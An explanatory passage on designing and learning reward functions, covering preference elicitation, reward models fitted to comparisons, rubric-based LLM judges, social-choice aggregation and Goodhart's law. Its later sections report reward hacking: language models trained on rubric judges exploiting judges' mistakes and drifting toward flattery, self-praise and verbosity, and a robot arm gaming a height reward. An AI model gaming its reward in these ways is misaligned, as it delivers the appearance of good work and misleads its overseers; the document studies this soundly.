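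Four years later, Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) reported the first test with people in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*. They asked ten people to choose between cancer classifiers shown as charts. The elicited weights made catching a cancer between 1.8 and 31 times as important as correctly clearing a healthy patient. For nine of the ten, the elicited measure agreed with more than 85 per cent of their choices in 15 further comparisons. All ten knew which mistake was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. This suggests that comparisons can reveal trade-offs people find hard to state.

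The accuracy of the weights is less clear. Ali and colleagues had no other method to compare with, and many random pairs of classifiers would rank the same way under quite different weights. The participants also weren't choosing for real patients. The formula counts only how many mistakes a classifier makes, so it can't reflect concern about which patients the classifier misdiagnoses.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

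A reward function for a robot or a language model depends on too many details for anyone to ask about them one by one. Developers instead collect many comparisons between pairs of trajectories or replies and fit a reward function to them. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that a person prefers A to B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

R(A) is the total reward of A. The probability is 0.5 if the two totals are equal, about 0.75 if A's total is 1.1 points higher, and about 0.95 if it is 3 points higher.

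A program fits the reward function by adjusting it to make the observed choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the sum of −log P over all the choices, where P is the probability that the formula gives to the option the person chose. If 75 out of 100 people prefer A to B, the best fit puts A 1.1 points above B. If all 100 prefer A, a larger gap always fits better, so the data put no upper limit on the gap.

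The method therefore learns the size of a difference from how often people disagree or make mistakes, which works badly for crashes. Passengers who always prefer a quick trip to staying parked, and staying parked to a crash, give the same answers whether a crash scores −50 or −10,000. Even at −50, the formula predicts less than one mistake in a billion billion comparisons between parking and crashing, so no realistic amount of data could distinguish the two scores. But the car should drive fast if a crash scores −50 and cautiously if it scores −10,000. To reveal the difference, people would have to compare gambles, or policies with known risks.

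Comparisons leave other things undetermined too. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that adding the same number to the reward for every step doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, but can reverse the task. An agent that loses a point per step until it reaches its goal will hurry there, but if it gains a point per step, it will never arrive. If each clip lasts only one step, the comparisons also contain no information about the discount factor.

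### Do people compare rewards or decisions?

The usual formula assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how good the decisions were, and so prefer the clip with less regret. For a clip in which nothing is left to chance, they define regret as

regret = V(start) − [reward during the clip + V(end)]

V is the best return available from a given situation. Their example has two clips of a car near a brick wall. Car A speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends just before it crashes. Car B starts in the path of a likely crash and escapes with a scrape. With some illustrative numbers:

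| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| V at the start | 10 | 9 |
| Reward during the clip | 0 | −1 |
| V at the end | −50 | 10 |
| Regret | 60 | 0 |

A's total reward is one point higher than B's, so the formula predicts that 73 per cent of people will prefer A. If people compare regret instead, nearly everyone should prefer B, which seems right. If people do prefer B but the designer assumes that they are comparing rewards, the fitted function must score the scrape above the approach, which is the reverse of the true rewards.

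Knox and colleagues prove that if people compare regret, unlimited comparisons reveal which policies are best. The best decisions, and only those, have zero regret, so the top-ranked clips show every action that a best policy can take. For total reward, the proof fails in the three cases already described: when people never make mistakes, when episodes can vary in length, and when clips last a single step. The result does not show that people actually compare regret.

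To find out, the researchers recruited people online and taught them to drive a simulated delivery van on a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The final data contained 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

The average of −log P on unseen choices was 0.57 for the regret formula and 0.62 for the total reward formula, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means that regret gave the actual choices a typical probability of 57 per cent, and total reward gave them 54 per cent. Regret predicted the choices better, but neither formula predicted individual answers well. Some people answered that two clips were equally good, which neither formula can predict with confidence. With enough preferences, both formulas produced rewards that led to nearly optimal driving, but with small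 samples regret did so more often.

The van task involved no chance, and the two accounts differ in another way when chance matters. With a crash at −50, driving fast is the best decision in the driving table, so it has no regret even on the trip that crashes. Staying parked has a regret of 4. The regret formula therefore predicts that 98 per cent of people would prefer a clip of the car crashing at speed to one of it staying parked. Knox and colleagues recognise this problem and suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or interface design can influence which they judge. They also suggest that the formula for clips without chance may fit better when people judge outcomes.

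### Written rubrics and model judges

Developers of language models have begun to replace some human comparisons with rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good reply, usually with a weight for each. A second language model, the judge, decides which criteria a reply meets, and a formula turns these verdicts into a reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that training on rubrics gave clearly better results than training on a judge's overall rating.

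Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, score a reply by adding the weights of the desirable criteria it meets and the undesirable ones it avoids, then dividing by the total of all the weights. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for telling the patient to go to hospital, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 2 for not inventing a dose. A reply that sends the patient to hospital but invents a dose and doesn't ask about symptoms earns 5/10. A reply that asks about symptoms and doesn't invent a dose, but never mentions the hospital, also earns 5/10. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, identify giving different replies the same score as a general weakness of adding up points. Someone still has to decide whether these two replies are equally good.

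On specific criteria, model judges can agree with experts about as often as experts agree with each other. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), which uses rubrics for financial reports, models agreed with human analysts on 85 per cent of items, compared with 81 per cent among the analysts themselves. In *LexRubric* (2026), a model judge agreed with three legal experts on 79 per cent of items. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports 89 per cent agreement, but its human raters were two of the paper's authors.

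LLM judges agree less with people when the criterion is subjective. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares five LLM judges with three people on questions about culture. When they rated how well an answer did its task, the correlation between judges and people was 88 per cent of the correlation between people. On two subjective rubrics applied to the same answers, the figures were 58 and 66 per cent.

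For training, a judge's accuracy on answers written by models matters most. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, tests whether a judge could replace a human marker. One judge passed the test on answers written by people but failed it on answers written by models. The sample of reviewers was small, but the result suggests that checking a judge only on human writing is not enough.

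Agreement among several judges is weak evidence that they are right. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) used five judges from three companies to rate news summaries, then had a model rewrite the parts of each rubric on which the judges disagreed most to make them clearer. Agreement among the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On medical conversations and casual dialogue, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. In *FinResearchBench II*, by contrast, unanimous judges usually agreed with the analysts. Both findings can be true, because judges may agree when a criterion is clear or when a rewritten criterion leads them all to the same misreading.

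### What a judge credits by mistake

A model trained on a judge's scores can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a language model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular intervals, they checked the criteria on which the model had just started to earn credit, and counted a credit as mistaken if three stronger models all rejected it.

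| Judge used in training | Mistaken new credits, medicine | Mistaken new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Stronger | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The judge made three kinds of mistakes, in roughly equal numbers. It accepted partial answers when the criterion required several things, treated points as stated when the reply only implied them, and accepted replies that were on topic but didn't make the required point. The stronger judge made these kinds of mistakes about a seventh as often.

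A stronger judge can't correct a poor rubric. Even when a model was trained with the stronger judge, models that used the rubric preferred its replies to those from before training, while models that judged the replies as a whole preferred the earlier ones. The trained model's replies covered more of the listed points but were less accurate, concise and relevant. Models made both kinds of judgement, so people might not agree with either. Most rubric criteria reward including something and few penalise adding too much, which could explain why the two kinds of judgement differed. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and long-windedness among the habits that rubric training can encourage. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge's score kept rising after a stronger judge's had begun to fall, a pattern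 that a later section explains.

### Where the designer's judgement goes

With elicitation, the designer no longer has to write down a crash score, but still has to choose the questions, the people who answer them and the formula for interpreting their answers, each of which can change the result.

In the van study, the researchers collected a second set of comparisons because the first contained too little information for the total-reward formula. Without the second set, rewards fitted with that formula led to driving worse than random. The choice of clips therefore partly determined whether the formula appeared to work.

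The researchers also excluded anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. This was reasonable, because they had told participants what everything was worth and could recognise a mistake. A designer trying to discover what people value doesn't know the right answers in advance, and someone who gives a strange answer may have misunderstood the question or may want something different. The designer must also decide whether to ask passengers, pedestrians or both. The next section covers how to combine their answers when they disagree.

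The result depends heavily on the formula. In the example of the car and the wall, the same preference for car B implies a high reward for scraping the wall under one formula and a sensible escape under the other. With rubrics, the result also depends on the judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same language model with five different judges, and the choice of judge alone produced a substantial spread in the final scores. Taking a simple average of the judges' scores did no better than using the best single judge.

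So elicitation still relies on the designer's intuition, but at a different step, and this can still be an improvement. The doctor in the cancer example knows something about missed diagnoses that the programmer doesn't, and comparisons give her a way to express it. The remaining assumptions are also easier to test than a made-up number. A designer can set aside some of the answers and check whether the fitted measure predicts them, or fit two formulas to the same answers and check whether the agent behaves differently.

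### Does asking create the preference?

All these methods assume that people have a preference before anyone asks. Some psychologists, including Paul Slovic, argue that people often construct their preferences while answering, using whatever the question brings to mind. On this view, interview methods give different results because they influence the preferences people form, not because they measure an existing preference inaccurately. A passenger who has never thought about a one-in-1,000 chance of a crash may have no attitude to it until the interviewer suggests a figure.

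One reply is that the preference exists and the answers contain errors, as in Boutilier's model of wrong yeses and noes. This works well for random slips, which average out over many questions, but not for the effect of question order, because a thousand people who hear the probabilities in the same order may all be pushed in the same direction.

The economist Charles Plott argued that people discover their preferences through practice, and that their choices become more consistent once they have experienced the results. This is plausible for a passenger choosing between a smooth ride and a quick one, but it is little help with choices about crashes, because nobody can practise making them.

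Others accept that the way a question is asked affects the answer, and try to use that influence well. Knox and colleagues suggest designing interfaces that encourage people to judge decisions by their regret, because such answers are more informative. Few would object to explaining a risk clearly or giving people time to think, though these also influence answers. But when an interface steers people towards answers that suit the learning algorithm, the designer helps shape the preferences that the algorithm is supposed to discover.

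Designers can still learn from people whose answers vary with the wording and order of the questions, because all the answers may lead to the same decision. Suppose the crash risk at which a passenger says they are indifferent varies in this way from one in 1,000 to one in 20. The crash score then ranges from −9,990 to −190, but every answer is below one in seven, so the car should drive cautiously. If the answers ranged from one in 20 to one in four, some would favour cautious driving and others fast driving. More questions of the same kind wouldn't settle the matter, and whoever picked the wording would be choosing how the car drives.

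## How should several objectives, or several people's, be combined?

Suppose a taxi can cross town by three routes, and its designer scores each route for passengers, who want a quick trip, and for residents, who want quiet:

| Route | Passengers | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| Main street | 10 | 0 |
| Ring road | 0 | 10 |
| Back road | 4 | 4 |

A list of scores like this gives only a partial ranking. One route is clearly better than another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. Economists call an option Pareto optimal if no other option is clearly better, which is true of every route here. To choose among them, the designer needs a rule that turns the scores into one number.

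### What a weighted sum leaves out

The most common rule multiplies the passengers' score by a weight w and the residents' score by 1 − w, then adds the two. Main street then scores 10w, the ring road 10(1 − w) and the back road 4. At least one of the first two numbers is always 5 or more, so the back road never wins. If it scored 6 for each group, it would win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. On a graph of the two scores, a weighted sum can select only points on the outer edge, and the back road, at (4, 4), lies inside the line from (10, 0) to (0, 10).

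A designer who adjusts the weights until the car behaves well, as the driving researchers did, would therefore never get it to choose the back road. A curved function can rank that route first. If each score x counts as −e^(−x), the back road totals −0.04 and the other two routes total −1.00 each.

Ignoring the back road can be right. A taxi that alternates between the main street and the ring road averages 5 for each group, which is better for everyone than the back road's 4. Whether this average is the right measure depends on when the designer applies the rule.

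### Averaging before or after

Suppose the designer's utility is the lower of the two scores, and the taxi tosses a coin between the main street and the ring road. Averaging the scores first gives (5, 5), so the utility is 5. Taking the utility of each outcome first gives 0 in both cases, so the average is 0. The back road is worth 4 under either method, so the coin toss is better than the back road only if the scores are averaged first.

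Vamplew and colleagues recommend averaging each objective's scores across episodes before applying the utility function if only long-run averages matter, and applying it to each episode before averaging if each episode matters. Residents who hear hundreds of taxis a year may care only about the average noise. But a patient who is treated once, with either a cure that has terrible side effects or a harmless pill that does nothing, gets no benefit from the two treatments' average scores for effectiveness and side effects.

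Averaging first can also seem fair when the scores belong to different people. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that if two people need something that only one can have, tossing a coin is better than just giving it to one of them. Averaging first gives the same ranking, which violates the independence axiom. But once the coin has landed, the utility is 0 again, so another toss would score higher on the same measure.

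A non-linear utility makes reward shaping riskier. Vamplew and colleagues warn that a bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged under ordinary rewards may change it when the utility applies to the total reward. They suggest keeping such a bonus as a separate objective.

### Priorities and thresholds

A designer who doesn't want to set weights can rank the aims by priority. Under this lexicographic rule, the taxi chooses the route with the best score for residents and considers passengers only to break ties. If a new route scores 9 for passengers and 9.9 for residents, the taxi still takes the ring road, and passengers lose 9 points so that residents can gain 0.1. Exact ties hardly ever occur with real measurements, so the second aim almost never affects the choice.

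A threshold avoids this. If residents must get at least 4 and passengers get as much as possible within that limit, the taxi takes the back road. But if a new survey lowers the back road's score for residents to 3.9, the taxi switches to the ring road, and passengers lose 4 points because of a change of 0.1. A threshold also gives no credit for exceeding it. A route worth 4.1 to passengers and 4 to residents would beat one worth 4 to passengers and 9 to residents.

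Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a mining company that might breach its supply contracts if it gambles on exploration. A rule against any breach could be too strict, since the managers might accept one for a large enough discovery. But they can't easily put a price on the damage to the company's reputation. The agent can learn the best policy for each price they might name and let the managers choose between the policies, as with the choice of a fraction for CVaR.

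When the scores belong to different people, someone has to choose on behalf of all of them. Two famous theorems seem to conflict on whether this can be done reasonably.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave the main argument for weighted sums. As Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, states it, the theorem assumes that:

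- each person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and so do the combined preferences
- if everyone is indifferent between two prospects, the combined preferences are indifferent too.

The combined value must then be a weighted sum of the individual values, plus a constant:

V = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …

The second assumption implies that the combined value depends only on the individual values. If a fair coin decides between two prospects, each person's value for the toss is halfway between their values for the two prospects, and the combined value is halfway between the two combined values. A function that always preserves halfway points is a weighted sum plus a constant. Anyone who prefers to maximise the lowest expected utility must therefore reject one of the assumptions, and Diamond's example is a reason to reject independence for the combined preferences.

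The theorem doesn't determine the weights, which may be zero or negative. Pitis keeps the second assumption weak so that a designer can count a sociopath's preference for an option against it. Every weight is positive under a stronger condition, which ranks one prospect above another whenever everyone finds it at least as good and someone finds it better. But utilities have no natural unit, so "equal weights" has no meaning until someone decides how one person's units compare with another's.

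The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose Ann wants to go to the beach and Ben to the mountains, and their car will reach whichever place has an open road. Each is 90 per cent sure that the open road leads to their own choice. Each values their choice at 1, the other's at 0 and a nearby park at 0.6, so both would rather set out than go to the park. But only one of them will get their choice, so setting out is worth 1 in total whatever the true probabilities are, while the park is worth 1.2. They agree only because at least one of them is wrong about the probabilities. Pitis suggests evaluating everyone's preferences with a single set of probabilities, such as the agent's own.

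### Why Arrow's theorem does not contradict it

Kenneth Arrow, another economist, proved in 1951 that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet four conditions at once:

- It produces a consistent ranking, whatever rankings people have.
- It ranks A above B if everyone does.
- Its order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.
- It doesn't always follow the same person's preferences regardless of everyone else's.

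Majority voting fails the first condition. If three residents rank the main street, ring road and back road in the orders main–ring–back, ring–back–main and back–main–ring, a majority prefers main to ring, ring to back, and back to main.

Arrow's rules use only rankings, whereas a weighted sum also uses how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose Ann scores the main street 10 and the ring road 9, while Ben scores them 0 and 5. With equal weights, the ring road wins by 14 to 10. If Ben's score for the main street rises to 4.5, the main street wins by 14.5 to 14, although nobody's ranking has changed, which Arrow's third condition forbids. Harsanyi's theorem concerns a single set of preferences, so it doesn't require a rule that works for every possible set.

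Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when each person has a utility function measuring how strongly they feel, if one person's utilities can't be compared with another's. The weighted sum avoids the result only because choosing the weights involves comparing people's utilities, and Harsanyi's theorem provides no method for doing that.

### Aims with different time preferences

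Weights cause a further problem when some aims are more patient than others. In an example from Pitis, an agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two values gives:

| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
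| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. The next day it faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that no rule can combine arbitrary preferences with different discount factors while satisfying Harsanyi's assumptions, giving every person or aim some influence, and never leading the agent to abandon its own plans. For example, if each step multiplies the value of future play by 0.5 and the value of future work by 0.9, the combined preference would need a single multiplier equal to both 0.5 and 0.9.

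The solution is to multiply each weight by its own discount factor at every step. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing once more first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent works as planned. The combined reward now depends on the history, even though each separate reward was Markov, but the agent needs to remember only one extra number for each aim.

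After ten days, however, play has only 0.3 per cent of the weight of work. The first day's preferences control everything that follows, which is hard to accept if each "day" is a generation of people. Pitis therefore proposes letting the influence of past weights fade. In a version where the agent gradually comes to want occasional play, one setting of this fading makes it play once, work for 14 days and then play every tenth day. Judged by the first day's preferences, this plan is worth 3.105 out of a possible 3.2. The theorem doesn't settle how quickly the influence should fade, which is a moral question.

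### What one reward model does with disagreement

Developers of language models usually pool many people's comparisons and fit a single reward function, often called a reward model, with the Bradley–Terry formula. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that when people truly disagree, this procedure combines their conflicting opinions as well as estimating a shared one, and that the developers may never have considered the rule it uses to combine them.

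Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, identify the rule as a version of the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. An option's Borda score is the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options. If there are unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and each option has its own reward, the fitted rewards rank options by this score. This is because, at the best fit, the average chance of winning that the formula predicts for each option equals the average share it won, and the predicted chance rises with the option's reward.

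Suppose 100 people compare the policies in the driving example. Sixty prefer fast to cautious and cautious to parked. The other forty prefer cautious to parked and parked to fast.

| Policy | Against fast | Against cautious | Against parked | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Cautious | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Parked | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Cautious driving gets the highest reward, about 0.3 above fast driving, although a majority prefers fast driving to either alternative. This may be a good compromise, since nobody ranks cautious driving last. But without the questions about parking, fast driving would have won by 60 to 40. So, as with minimax regret, an option the car never uses can change how it drives.

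Preparing the data can also change the result. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace the answers for each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the model. This turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win, and puts fast driving first. The number of similar options also matters. If 70 people had preferred fast driving, it would have led by 70 to 65 per cent, but adding a second parking place that people consider equivalent to the first would raise cautious driving to 77 per cent, ahead of fast driving. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so this is likely to happen in practice. Procaccia and colleagues propose correcting for it by weighting comparisons differently.

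People can also manipulate the Borda count. If the sixty who prefer fast driving falsely rank cautious driving last, its score falls to 40 per cent and fast driving wins.

### Can better methods recover how much people care?

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to university. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for poor students, so the reward model learns to favour answers that leave that information out. If the information benefits 20 per cent of users by 10 and makes the others worse off by 1, including it is worth 1.2 on average. But the comparisons look the same whether the benefit is 10 or 0.1. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options correctly by average utility from such data, even with unlimited comparisons.

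Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can reduce average utility. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a number β determines how reliably people's answers reflect them. At β = 5, a person chooses an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 about 99 per cent of the time. If each person answers only one question, any method can fall short of the best average utility by a factor of about 2.5. For large β, the worst case for an ordinary reward model is at least about twice as bad as this limit, and it can be far worse if the new model must stay close to the original.

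Nash learning from human feedback has the best possible worst-case guarantee. It uses no reward model and instead looks for a mixture of replies that no other mixture would beat more than half the time. But it doesn't always give better results than methods with weaker guarantees. With the sixty and forty people above, it chooses fast driving even if the sixty would gain almost nothing from it and the forty are terrified.

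Another approach is to detect disagreement and treat it cautiously. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on people's comparisons of replies, some judged on helpfulness and others on harmlessness, without labels showing which was which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25 per cent of the time. They also trained a model to predict a range of scores for each reply, and judged replies by a score near the bottom of the range. This reduced the figure to 13 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. The method suits cases where a strong objection should count for more than strong support. It would not help the poor students if enough of the other users disliked reading about grants.

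If developers know who gave each answer, they can instead fit a reward for each group and combine the rewards explicitly. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reports that a weighted sum, plus an optional constant, is the only combination that gives the same best policy for every set of rewards consistent with the data. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of anyone's rewards, so adding 10 to all of one group's rewards fits the data equally well. That change can alter which option has the highest minimum reward across groups, but it doesn't affect how a weighted sum ranks the options.

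### When everyone agrees and the reward does not

The Borda count at least ranks A above B whenever everyone does. Real reward models can violate even this condition, because they have to score new replies and so can't give each reply its own separate number. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study rewards that are weighted sums of a reply's features. They prove that fitting such a reward with any of the usual formulas can violate two axioms:

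- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers A to B, A gets the higher reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority's choices form a consistent ranking that the reward can express, the reward produces that ranking.

The Borda count already violates the second axiom in the driving example. A simplified case from Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, shows how the first can fail with a single person. Suppose each reply has a score for detail and a score for politeness, and the person values detail at 0.5 a point and politeness at 1:

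| Reply | Detail | Politeness | Person's value | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | −0.01 |

The squares of the two fitted weights must add up to 1. Separating A clearly from the others improves the fit most, so nearly all the weight goes to detail. This reverses the order of B and C, but it barely worsens the fit because the two replies are so similar. With several people, the weights don't need an imposed limit. When people disagree about a pair, a large difference in reward always gives some of their answers a very low probability, which keeps the fitted weights from becoming large.

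Ge and colleagues propose a rule that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top. At each place, it considers only the replies that a weighted sum of features can put there without overriding a unanimous preference, and it chooses the one that beats the most other replies by majority vote. They present this as a theoretical result and do not claim that it outperforms current practice.

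Both axioms can still fail with more flexible rewards. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and also prove that Pareto optimality can fail for small neural networks. For weighted sums, they show that Pareto optimality holds, though the majority axiom can still fail, when every compared pair differs by the same amount and the differences are spread evenly over all directions. No real dataset meets these conditions, but the result suggests that developers could reduce Pareto failures by choosing the comparisons more carefully.

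Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note an incorrect value in the original proof by Ge and colleagues, but it doesn't affect the conclusion. Their own method adds a small correction to each reply's reward so that both axioms hold. The method can't correct replies that the model hasn't seen, so it also looks for weights that violate the axioms less often without the corrections. On one real dataset, this reduced violations by 16 per cent compared with an ordinary fit.

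How much these failures matter depends on who the "voters" are. Large groups are rarely unanimous, so Hollender and Kraiczy instead apply the axioms with a short list of written principles, such as honesty and helpfulness, as the voters. A reward that gives a higher score to the less honest and less helpful of two replies is clearly wrong, whatever the right weights for the principles are.

### Can the weights be justified?

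Harsanyi's theorem gives a designer who accepts its assumptions a good reason to use a weighted sum of people's utilities, but no reason to choose particular weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, on the grounds that an impartial person would choose as if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected. But that person must still decide how a pedestrian's broken leg compares with a passenger's ten-minute delay, and equally impartial people may disagree.

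Designers can still rule out some weights by looking at what they imply. Suppose that, on the designer's common scale, fast driving is 0.9 points better than cautious driving for passengers, as in the original table, and 3 points worse for pedestrians. Fast driving is then better overall only if a point for pedestrians counts for less than 0.3 of a point for passengers, which a company would find hard to defend. The company might have no argument for choosing between a ratio of 1 and a ratio of 1.2, but here the choice wouldn't matter, because the car should drive cautiously either way.

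The weights can be partly justified, and sometimes that is enough to settle a decision. Where it isn't, the designer should state the weights and who chose them. A threshold, a Borda count or a choice of whom to survey also determines whose interests take priority, so using one of these instead of explicit weights doesn't avoid the judgement. A pedestrian can object to a published ratio of 0.3, but is unlikely to notice the same priority in a reward model fitted only to passengers' answers.

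## What happens when an agent optimises a measure that is only roughly right?

When people optimise a measure, they often weaken the relationship that made it useful. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who argued in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once a government uses them to control the economy. University rankings, for example, reward selectivity because good universities turn many applicants away. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) mentions universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to appear more selective.

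Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores highly on a proxy but does badly on the intended measure. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to put a red block on top of a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm turned the block upside down instead of stacking it.

### How selection finds the errors

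A measure can agree closely with true value on most behaviour and still be a poor guide to the best behaviour. Suppose a designer can choose among many policies whose true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The measure is exactly right for 999 policies in every 1,000 and gives the other one 10 points too many, whatever its true value. Over all the policies, the correlation between measure and value is 0.95. The designer tries some policies at random and keeps the one with the highest score:

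| Policies tried | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | Share of the score that is error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 6% |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 87% |

A faulty score is unlikely among ten policies but almost certain among ten thousand, and it is higher than any correct score. Going from 100 policies to 1,000 more than doubles the highest score but makes the policy that earns it worse. If the faulty scores belonged mainly to harmful policies, the top-scoring policy could be worse than one picked at random.

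The kind of error matters more than the correlation between scores and true values, because a few large errors can do more damage than many moderate ones. Suppose every score contains some error, which follows the same bell curve as the true values. The correlation is then only 0.71, but the highest-scoring policy's true value averages half its score however many policies the designer tries, so a longer search still finds better policies.

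David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law in 2018:

- The highest scores partly reflect error, as in the table.
- The relationship between measure and value changes at extreme scores.
- The measure doesn't cause the value. Cars go fast on clear roads, but driving faster doesn't clear the road.
- Someone with other aims manipulates the measure.

### When the measure leaves something out

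A designer can catch a random error by independently scoring the top-scoring option again. Scoring it again doesn't help if the measure omits something that matters, because each new score will omit it too.

In the driving example, suppose the score of −50 for a crash counts damage to the car but not injuries, and the true score, which includes both, is −100. A car that has always driven cautiously earns 4 on clear roads and −5 on obstructed ones under both the incomplete reward and the true one, so the two rewards are perfectly correlated in its record. But an agent that optimises the incomplete reward drives fast, which has an expected return of 4 under that reward and −1 under the true one.

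The damage can be much greater when the omitted feature competes with the measured ones. According to Skalse and colleagues, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved in 2020 that optimising a proxy that includes only some of the valued features can make the true reward arbitrarily low. The proof assumes that each further unit of a feature adds less value than the one before and requires giving up more of the other features. The agent therefore gives up increasing amounts of the omitted features for ever smaller gains in the included ones.

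Some omissions from a reward are harmless. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks one set of clean rooms above another that the owner prefers. If it counts only the attic, it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth twice as much. In this example, the designer can leave rooms out as long as the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single room that remains.

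### The unhackability theorem

Skalse and colleagues turn this into a general definition. Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns under two reward functions. The two are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If there is no such pair, they are unhackable, and a change of policy that raises the proxy can never lower the true return.

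Their main theorem is that when the agent may use any stochastic policy (one that can choose actions at random), a proxy is unhackable only if it is equivalent to the true reward or one of the two is trivial. Equivalent rewards rank all policies the same way, and a trivial reward gives every policy the same value.

The cleaning robot's reward for the attic and bedroom, which seemed safe, is hackable once the robot can choose at random. Cleaning the attic on half of all days scores 0.5 and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while cleaning the kitchen every day scores 0 but is worth 1.

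Even a tiny error in a reward can change which of two policies scores higher. Suppose the designer of the original driving reward scores a crash at −49 instead of −50. Fast driving is then worth 4.1 instead of 4, and the three policies keep their order. But a car that drives fast on 76 per cent of trips and stays parked on the rest earns 3.12 under the faulty reward, slightly more than the 3.1 for cautious driving. Under the true reward, it earns only 3.04.

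The reason is geometric. As in the section on regret, a policy's expected return is the sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, weighted by the rewards. We can picture each policy as a point on a map and each reward function as a slope across it. If two slopes rise in different directions, some step always goes up one and down the other. An agent that can slightly adjust the probabilities of its actions in every situation can take a small step in any direction, so one reward function can safely stand in for another only if their slopes rise in exactly the same direction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends this picture to agents whose model of the environment is wrong.

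Skalse and colleagues prove that the result still holds if the agent considers only near-optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones, because each set contains policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

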